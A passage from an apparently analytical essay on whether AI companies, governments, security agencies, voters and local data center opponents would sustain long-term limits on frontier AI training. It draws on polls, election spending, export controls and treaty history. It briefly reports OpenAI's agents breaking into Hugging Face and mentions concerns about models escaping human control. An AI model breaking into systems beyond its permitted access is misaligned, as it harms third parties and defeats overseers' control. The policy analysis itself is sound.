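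These decisions had real costs, and they show that a leading developer can stop a large training run quickly. However, the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI decided when each began and ended.

The company was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported in September that Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival labs while OpenAI was refusing new subscribers to its $200 plan for lack of capacity. A company short of chips gives up less by training less, because it can use the chips to serve customers. The shortage does not show that OpenAI's safety concerns were false, but OpenAI would give up more by making the same decision when chips were plentiful.

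OpenAI changed its procedures as a result. In late September it proposed that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). It described a full "safety case," a structured argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries, as an "aspirational north star." By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Such controls make it easier both to stop a dangerous run and to argue that the next one is safe enough to start.

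### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran the safety measures it had promised for them. The February 2026 version dropped this unconditional commitment. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

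The reasoning is sensible for a company in a race, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The promise lasted about two and a half years, and Anthropic removed it without anyone else's permission, which would have been harder to do with a law.

By November 2026 Anthropic wanted other companies to face limits too. Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits, and evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access. It would also govern the pace of frontier development generally and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI on their own.

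Anthropic has started to bring in such evaluators voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Auditing firms could eventually gain their own stake in these rules. But a limit on the speed of development is a weak way to keep certain models from ever existing, because a slower company still builds them eventually.

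### A limit that each company sets for itself

The "common limits" that OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November depend on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress the text it learns from before reinforcement learning. A lower loss means better compression, so each limit would be a loss that a lab promised not to go below until its oversight had improved.

Kaplan answered in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which labs rarely do. He said he was eager to work on shared measures and that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay above the agreed loss and still make its models much better at writing code or doing research.

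Each lab would adopt the limits individually, so a lab that crossed one would lose some reputation and perhaps some employees. That may be enough to restrain the leading labs while they are closely matched and worried. It is less likely to restrain a company that thinks it is about to lose to a rival, or one with new management.

### State laws and the White House accord

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By September 2026, according to OpenAI executive Chris Lehane, OpenAI had supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all frontier safety laws or bills.

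SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they may train. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how it would comply with this law and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI cannot recover what it invested in these preparations, though the amount is small for a company of its size. Having made this investment, it might defend the reporting rules against repeal and want competitors to follow them too.

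On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary. In December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31, 2027. A company can meet these commitments while still training a larger model every year. The accord may still help later limits work, since any such limit would need people inside the companies who knew what was being trained.

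### Chipmakers and cloud providers

Nvidia gets about 90% of its revenue from data centers, so a training compute threshold would directly threaten its sales. Unlike an AI company, Nvidia has no special reason to fear losing a race between labs. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against a bill that would have made it offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

The companies that rent out computing power have financial ties to the AI developers. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply its computing power. A halt on training could reduce the value of these companies' stakes in the developers and leave them with data centers built for customers who no longer needed them. In Coate and Morris's terms, the cloud companies have already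 moved to the sector that a restraint would shrink.

AI companies might tolerate a slowdown that kept their equipment busy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company normally devotes 66 percent of its computing power to making models more capable. Under the proposal, that share would fall to 20 percent, while 51 percent would go to serving customers. Capabilities research would lose about 70 percent of its computing power, but the company would not have to switch off any chips.

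To check this, each company would log every job's chip time and purpose. Dean and Larsen warn that a basic version of the system could not verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to disguise research as something else. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. Suppliers would still have reason to oppose the scheme if it lasted decades, since customers who never got better models would probably order fewer new chips.

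### Leading the Future and Public First

The industry's largest political operation, Leading the Future, opposes strict rules. It is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million to support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026 it had raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

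Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that a second industry group, Innovation Council Action, has the same goal. Preemption doesn't necessarily work against limits on AI, because a national limit would cover more companies than a state one. But if the national law were weak, preemption would prevent states from passing stronger ones.

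The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its nonprofit arm had raised about $80 million by the end of June 2026 and does not disclose its donors.

The donors were often executives rather than companies:

| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists | $25 million each | Leading the Future |
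| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | $25 million of a promised $50 million | Leading the Future |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Leading the Future |
| Anthropic | At least $20 million, not for use in elections | Public First's nonprofit |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | $1 million | Public First |
| OpenAI employees | About $220,000 | Three candidates directly |

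OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) said the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates and called the Brockmans' support personal. But the company was not fully separate from the network. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane was one of several people who advised on creating it.

### The race for New York's 12th District

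Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in 2026. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent but did not gain an ally. Bores said afterward that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI."

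OpenAI's president had thus helped pay for a campaign against a co-author of a law that OpenAI said it supported. Even if OpenAI's support was sincere, it did not offset the money on the other side. Legislators considering a stricter bill could see that they might face a similar campaign.

### The retreat before November

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. By then, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become.

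The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch that Stan cited after the election. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million.

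Spending in safe seats does little to change who wins, but it can earn a politician's goodwill. Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*, describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs use such spending to reward loyalty and raise their success rate. These super PACs spent about $170 million in the same elections, more than twice as much as the AI groups. Most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

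Democrats won control of Congress, and pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the industry still has an advantage after one bad election, because its donors can easily afford to raise another $140 million and spend it less conspicuously. Sledge found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware.

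### Employees as a check on executives

Pressure from OpenAI staff led the company's president, Greg Brockman, to back out of a second $25 million donation to the super PAC Leading the Future, which outside critics had not achieved. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reported that he told employees he had no plans to make the donation and called the matter "so much of a distraction." Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, traced the decision to employees' complaints in internal messages. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, also described intense public criticism.

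Some technology workers now support their own super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. By June 30, it had received $741,778, about a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main committee had raised (Inc., 2026). In October, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million in spending against three House candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Tomorrow Together, another committee that favors regulation, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). One of them, Jon Husted of Ohio, lost, but other groups spent far more on that race.

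Employees who worry about catastrophe are hard to buy off, and companies need their skills. But they are few, and their shares gain value when the company grows. Those who object most strongly may also resign, which may make it easier for the company to keep training models.

### Would their support last?

Of all the interest groups, AI companies are by far the best able to organize and spend money, and their influence is likely to grow as their models become more useful to governments. If they wanted to, they could defend a limit through every year when the issue gets little public attention.

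AI companies' own interests weaken them as defenders of limits. A leading company gains from a limit on development only if the limit binds its rivals and keeps newcomers from catching up. A company that can get the rule relaxed can always profit from a stronger model, so no outsider would need to buy it off. The temptation grows each year as better algorithms make the forbidden model cheaper to train.

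The movement for AI regulation also depends partly on money from one of these companies, Anthropic. Its gifts to Public First's nonprofit have paid for public education that helps supporters of stronger rules. But that money comes from selling AI, and Anthropic supports a slower pace rather than a halt. If campaigners asked for a limit that would rule out Anthropic's next model, they might lose one of their largest donors.

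### Limits on others and limits on themselves

A company might defend some limits for decades. Export controls on advanced chips are a good example, since they slow Chinese competitors and cost American AI developers very little. Amodei wants to keep them even while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Licensing could also last, because license holders would want to keep newcomers out. Companies that sell access to closed models would also profit from a ban on powerful open-weight ones, although OpenAI has argued against treating open models this way.

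No leading AI company has kept a limit on its own best models for long. OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise after less than three years.

Companies might come to defend a ceiling once a government had kept it in place for several years. By then they would have dismissed many of the people who train frontier models and reorganized around selling the models they had. Repeal would let a newcomer with a fresh team overtake them. Germany's electricity companies long opposed the nuclear phaseout but came to prefer it for a similar reason. But someone else would have to defend the ceiling during the years when the companies could still easily resume training.

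## Would governments and their security agencies sustain restraint?

The government that enacts a ceiling is the obvious candidate to defend it through those first years, because it has tax revenue, police powers and permanent staff. Governments enforced nearly all the historical restraints that lasted. But a government also has its own interests, and its agencies often disagree about them. A finance ministry that wants growth and an army that wants better weapons may both oppose a limit that the intelligence service favors.

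### Why the leading powers might stop, and why they might race

The United States and China both have reasons to want limits. A model that helps amateurs make weapons or break into power grids is a particular threat to well-armed governments, because it narrows their advantage over everyone else. Both governments also dislike domestic rivals, and officials could become dependent on a company whose model was far more capable than anything the state had. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) argues that both countries have a strong interest in cooperating on AI safety despite their competition. But two of the measures it suggests, joint risk assessment and academic collaboration, would not require either country to stop training models.

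Both governments also expect stronger models to bring economic growth and military power, and neither can be sure that the other would stop. An invented example shows how their interests might differ. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, and a catastrophe that hits both at −1,000. A verified freeze is worth 60 to the leader, because it preserves the lead, and 40 to the follower. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, and racing brings a catastrophe with probability r, then racing is worth this much to the leader:

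80(1 − r) − 1,000r = 80 − 1,080r

This is less than 60 if r exceeds about 1.9 percent. The table shows the same calculation for the follower and for a closer race.

| | Leader has an 80 percent chance of winning | Leader has a 55 percent chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Leader prefers a freeze | if the risk is above 1.9 percent | at any risk |
| Follower prefers a freeze | at any risk | if the risk is above 0.5 percent |

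The numbers are arbitrary, but they suggest that as the lead shrinks, the leader becomes more interested in a freeze and the follower less. A working freeze would hold the gap between their models steady, but the follower could keep catching up in chipmaking, so an agreement that suits both governments when they sign it may not suit both ten years later. Beliefs about the danger also matter a lot. In the example, a government that puts the risk at 10 percent prefers a freeze in every case, while one that puts it at 0.1 percent prefers a freeze in only half of them.

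### Are chip controls restraint or rivalry?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the controls have expanded over the long term "in fits and starts." In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

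Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need a license to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

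The rule's threshold for "significant" is 12 million units. A chip's units are its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. That many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about 15 days. The treaty would monitor clusters almost fifty times smaller than the rule's threshold.

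The rule also has a different purpose, which is mainly rivalry. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, called the United States the global leader in advanced computing and said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology." The controls may well slow AI development in China, which is in second place. The Business Times reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. But the most capable models are American, and the rule does nothing to slow them.

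Supporters of restraint could still favor them. A country three months ahead cannot pause for much longer than three months without losing its lead, while a country a year ahead could pause for longer. However, the example above suggests that a government with a comfortable lead also has less reason to want a pause.

The controls also make an agreement with China harder to reach. A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, argued that repeated unilateral export controls had damaged trust between the major powers and held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. Yang Jianlei (2026) argued in another Party journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, that outside pressure often stimulates innovation and could push China to develop its own chips and software. If that happened, inspectors would have a second chip supply chain to monitor. Barnett considers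 the current concentration of chipmaking an asset for any future restraint and recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it.

### Would the enforcers keep monitoring chips?

Export controls create some of the monitoring needed to restrain AI. Officials have to find out where chips are, who uses them and who owns the companies using them. Even after a sale, the November rule may require the owner to get a license before transferring chips or putting them to a restricted use. Barnett recommends stricter enforcement against smuggling and location trackers built into new chips, partly because governments would need both measures to restrain AI later. Companies that have paid for compliance staff and tracking systems may want competitors to face the same rules.

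But BIS does not look committed to defending its own rule. It said in its announcement that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the rule, so it may not fight very hard to keep it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that the Commerce Department was already facing criticism and that the rule could help it respond.

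The agencies also focus abroad. Most AI chips are in American data centers, which export controls largely do not restrict. An office that grows because of rivalry with China has a lasting interest in tracking chips that might reach Chinese companies, but this does not give it a reason to support limits on American training. It might welcome the job of verifying an agreement with China, or it might oppose the agreement for ending the policy that funds its staff.

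### The pause in cryptography research

In late 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications, slowed some work at the frontier AI companies. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the agency was alarmed after Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had stopped.

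In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The companies did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

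The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to Geo News. Researchers at AI companies might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking result first. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman said the government was right to make such decisions.

If the sources are right, the NSA stopped a line of research at three leading AI companies without a new law. It may also have slowed other work, since VandeHei reports that the agency sometimes delays unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models.

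However, the NSA has a reason to want the dangerous ability for itself, because seeing code-breaking discoveries first would help it read other countries' communications. The reported request covered cryptography research but let the companies keep training the models that do it. An agency with this motive might spend decades defending a rule about who may use a powerful model, while still wanting the model to exist.

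Secrecy could help such a restraint last, since few people would know to campaign against it. But outsiders couldn't defend it either, and a new director could drop it without explaining why. This restraint became public within months, and it had already caused considerable frustration. One source told Reuters that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A clearance requirement would also exclude many of the foreign experts American labs employ.

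The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that foreign companies would do the research anyway, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In the 1990s, the American government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. Unlike encryption, today's frontier AI research needs large numbers of chips that governments can track, but better algorithms will make this tracking less effective.

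### How seriously does China take the danger?

Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic, including models that escape human control, according to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. Such standards could make developers test models more carefully without limiting how large the models become.

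The *Qiushi* essay went further in describing the danger. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It argued that no country can manage these risks alone because they cross borders.

Readers disagree about how much the essay's warning matters. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks no Chinese outlet this authoritative has used stronger words about existential risk. But the essay does not call for slowing down, and others may treat it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

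Its recommendations favor the cautious reading. *Qiushi* proposed firm safety limits and human control, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment. It recommended starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. Yang's article, published five months earlier, treated AI as a tool of production and criticized panic about machines replacing people. Party journals print more than one view, so a single essay is weak evidence of a change in policy. The essay may still make it safer for Chinese officials to argue for limits.

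On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which is a limit on how AI is used. China's published record of the meeting contains few details.

China's leaders would not have to defend a limit in competitive elections, but they could also abandon one without a public vote. They have reasons to expect success in a long race. Yang lists abundant electricity, a complete range of industries and a huge domestic market among China's strengths, and a shortage of advanced training chips among its weaknesses. If China overcame that shortage, its leaders might see a limit as a way to deny the country the benefits of doing so.

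### Countries without frontier labs

Most governments would share the danger from frontier AI but have no say in how companies develop it. They also have less to lose from a limit on training, because their own companies are not close to reaching it. If they could keep using existing models, the limit would protect them and they would give up little at first.

Poorer countries would object that a ceiling preserves other countries' lead. An essay in *Qiushi* cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture capital for AI. Poorer countries might therefore demand access to computing power and useful applications in return for their consent, much as countries without nuclear weapons received civilian nuclear technology. The *Qiushi* essay already recommends offering poorer countries computing power and training.

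These countries also have things that the leading powers need. The Netherlands and Taiwan could refuse to supply a country that broke the rules. Others have cheap electricity, which AI companies increasingly need. Zhou Li (2026), a Chinese commentator, writes that OpenAI suspended a large computing project in northeast England in April 2026 because industrial electricity cost about four times as much in Britain as in the United States or Finland, and a grid connection could take three to eight years. Quebec, the Nordic countries and France have more favorable conditions. Restraint would be much stronger if all of them refused to host forbidden training.

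However, the reward for hosting forbidden training would grow as more countries refused. Suppose developers want to spend $100 billion on prohibited data centers and 20 countries are willing to host them. Each country would receive $5 billion on average. If 19 of them refused, the last could receive the whole $100 billion. Researchers might also move there, which Barnett warns would undermine attempts to track their work.

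A host would still need chips, and American law can apply to suppliers in other countries. Under the November rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Stan reports that American officials suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of passing on Nvidia chips. But the fate of the AI Diffusion Rule suggests that many governments would resist a worldwide licensing system run from Washington. They might accept one more readily if it also applied to American companies and gave other countries a share in running it.

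### Would governments admit inspectors?

A major power might refuse inspections even if it intended to comply. Some of its chips may be in military data centers, where inspectors could learn other secrets. Barnett notes that a state with no secret AI program would still need a way to prove this to its rivals. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips, which would make each more suspicious of the others' declarations.

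In reply, Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He thinks leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections for AI today but might if they saw no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe. Satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales could reduce the number of sensitive sites inspectors had to enter.

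START is good evidence that rivals can accept inspections, but weaker evidence that they can arrange them quickly. Negotiations for the first treaty ran from 1982 to 1991. If an AI treaty took as long, algorithms might improve so much that inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters. START inspectors checked missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large and countable. AI inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but they could not count algorithms or be certain that nobody had copied a model.

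The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. The United States had set up an agency for on-site inspections in 1988 and later made it part of a larger defense agency, which continued after the inspections ended. Inspectors can keep their jobs by taking on other work, and they have little power to preserve a treaty if their government or its rival wants to leave.

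### Deterrence in a more divided world

Governments would also have to expect others to detect and punish violations. Suppose inspectors detect 80 percent of violations, and other governments punish half of those. A violator then has a 40 percent chance of punishment, so to deter cheating, the penalty must be at least two and a half times the gain. Trade sanctions may not be enough for a technology that might bring military dominance. Barnett thinks extreme cases might require military force, which leaders may be unwilling to use.

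He argues, though, that leaders worried enough to restrain their own countries would probably be worried enough to punish others. This is plausible for the leaders who sign the agreement. But over several decades, their successors would inherit the threat to punish other countries and might not share the fear behind it. If the restraint worked, they would also have no disaster to cite as a reason for continuing it.

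Barnett's plan also assumes that the United States and China can each bring in their allies. But frontier development may spread to other countries, and more governments may stop following either power. Smaller countries are already adding AI chips rapidly, though most AI chips remain in the United States. A war between the United States and China would make cooperation practically impossible and give both a strong reason to build better models.

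### How governments fare on the four tests

| | Gains from a limit on development | Can organize and pay | Hard to buy off | Keeps its power as AI advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | If rivals comply and leaders fear the danger | Yes | No, since it wants growth and military strength | Probably |
| Chinese government | If rivals comply; more so while it trails | Yes | No, for the same reasons | Probably |
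| Security agencies | Mostly from limits on others' access | Yes | Not if they can have exclusive access | Yes, if they can use the best models |
| Countries without frontier labs | Usually | Only with difficulty, since there are many | Some could profit from hosting | Doubtful without better access |

Governments pass the second test more easily than any other group, because they can tax people to pay for inspectors. They do worst on the third, because an AI company does not have to bribe a government that already wants the growth and weapons stronger models could bring. A financial stake would add to the temptation to loosen limits. Zhou Li writes that Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5 percent of their shares in a vehicle chosen by the government. A 5 percent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, and a limit that halved the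 company's value would cost the government $25 billion.

Security agencies could be more dependable supporters of limits than elected leaders, as long as the agencies see stronger models as a threat to the state. They would be most likely to withdraw that support if a company offered them a model that no rival had.

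## Can voters, local opponents of data centers and faith groups keep up the pressure?

Elected leaders are more likely to keep a limit on AI if they expect to lose votes by dropping it. In late 2026 most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, and voters in dozens of towns had just turned against data centers. But few people chose candidates because of AI, and the local opponents were mainly worried about their homes and electricity bills.

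### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 American adults whether AI in the United States was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast.

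That share was almost the same as in February, when 63 percent chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew let people answer "not sure," so the two results are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls, but the incident does not seem to have changed many minds about the pace of AI.

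Quinnipiac University asked a more alarming question the same month: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. The words "could potentially" make it easy to express concern, since a person who put the risk at one in a thousand might honestly answer "somewhat concerned."

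Quinnipiac's other questions are better evidence about policy. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When people chose among four statements about pace, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A slowdown is therefore much more popular than a halt, and none of these questions was about a halt lasting decades.

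The public's unease has lasted for several years. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected respondents, and all five found more negative than positive views of AI. In Pew's surveys, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and more than five to one in June 2026.

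However, the fear of extinction has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who fear this rose from 42 to 61 percent between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45 to 44 percent. If limiting AI becomes a left-wing cause, each Republican victory could threaten the limits.

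Opinion also differs between countries. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault 2026) reports that Gallup found more fear in wealthy countries with many daily users, so using AI does not seem to reassure people. International limits would need support in several countries, and voters in some of them may see little reason for limits.

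### Few people vote on AI

Far more people hold an opinion about AI than vote on it. In a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2 percent did both. People may think politicians can't do anything about extinction, or may not really believe the answer they gave.

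Other polls taken before the November election show similar priorities. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, found that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Gallup's respondents put the economy, health care and the war with Iran first. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites an AP-NORC survey in which AI ranked well behind the economy and the cost of living.

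Voters who care about AI also don't know whom to support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about four in ten Americans trust neither party to handle AI. Germany's anti-nuclear voters could support the Greens, and other parties feared losing votes to them. American voters who want limits on AI have no such party, although they can support individual candidates in primaries.

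AI did influence the election through concern about the cost of living. Many people blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, and voters who named the economy as their top issue may have been thinking of those bills.

### The votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

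A measure usually reaches the ballot where somebody has already organized against a project, so these towns are not a random sample. But surveys also show national opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area in May 2026, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. TechRadar (2026) reports an August poll in which 4 percent of voters would strongly support a nearby project, down from 13 percent a year earlier.

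Most opposition to data centers does not seem to come from fear of AI itself. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between March and the summer of 2026, while Americans' views on AI's effects and on regulating it stayed essentially the same. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters' main concerns in November were energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental groups had been organizing against for years.

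### Why neighbors are such effective opponents

Homeowners near a proposed data center have a concentrated interest. Suppose the project would lower the value of 200 homes by $20,000 each. The owners would lose $4 million in total, and each would have enough at stake to attend hearings and help pay a lawyer. Because they are neighbors, they can organize easily and would feel awkward leaving all the work to others.

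Local opponents of data centers also have a lasting interest. A printer's grievance ended when the printer retired, but when someone sells a house near a data center, the buyer has the same reasons to object to noise, diesel fumes or a fall in the home's value.

Local opponents also have something close to a veto, because most large projects need zoning approval from a city or county. Residents can pressure the council, vote out its members, sue over procedural mistakes or, in many places, force a referendum. The main weakness of this veto is that states give local governments their zoning powers and can take them away.

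Electricity customers have smaller stakes. An extra $5 a month costs a household $60 a year, too little to justify a campaign, although a utility with a million customers would collect $60 million. But customers have an unusual advantage because state commissions must approve the rates of most private utilities, and most states have a public advocate who represents customers in these cases. The advocate's office has staff and a legal right to see the utility's figures even when the public has lost interest, so it overcomes the problem Olson described for consumers.

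### How companies can satisfy them

The problems that data centers cause for homeowners and electricity customers can be solved without limiting frontier AI. A homeowner's problem is solved if the data center goes to another county, and an electricity customer's if the company pays for the power plants and transmission lines it needs.

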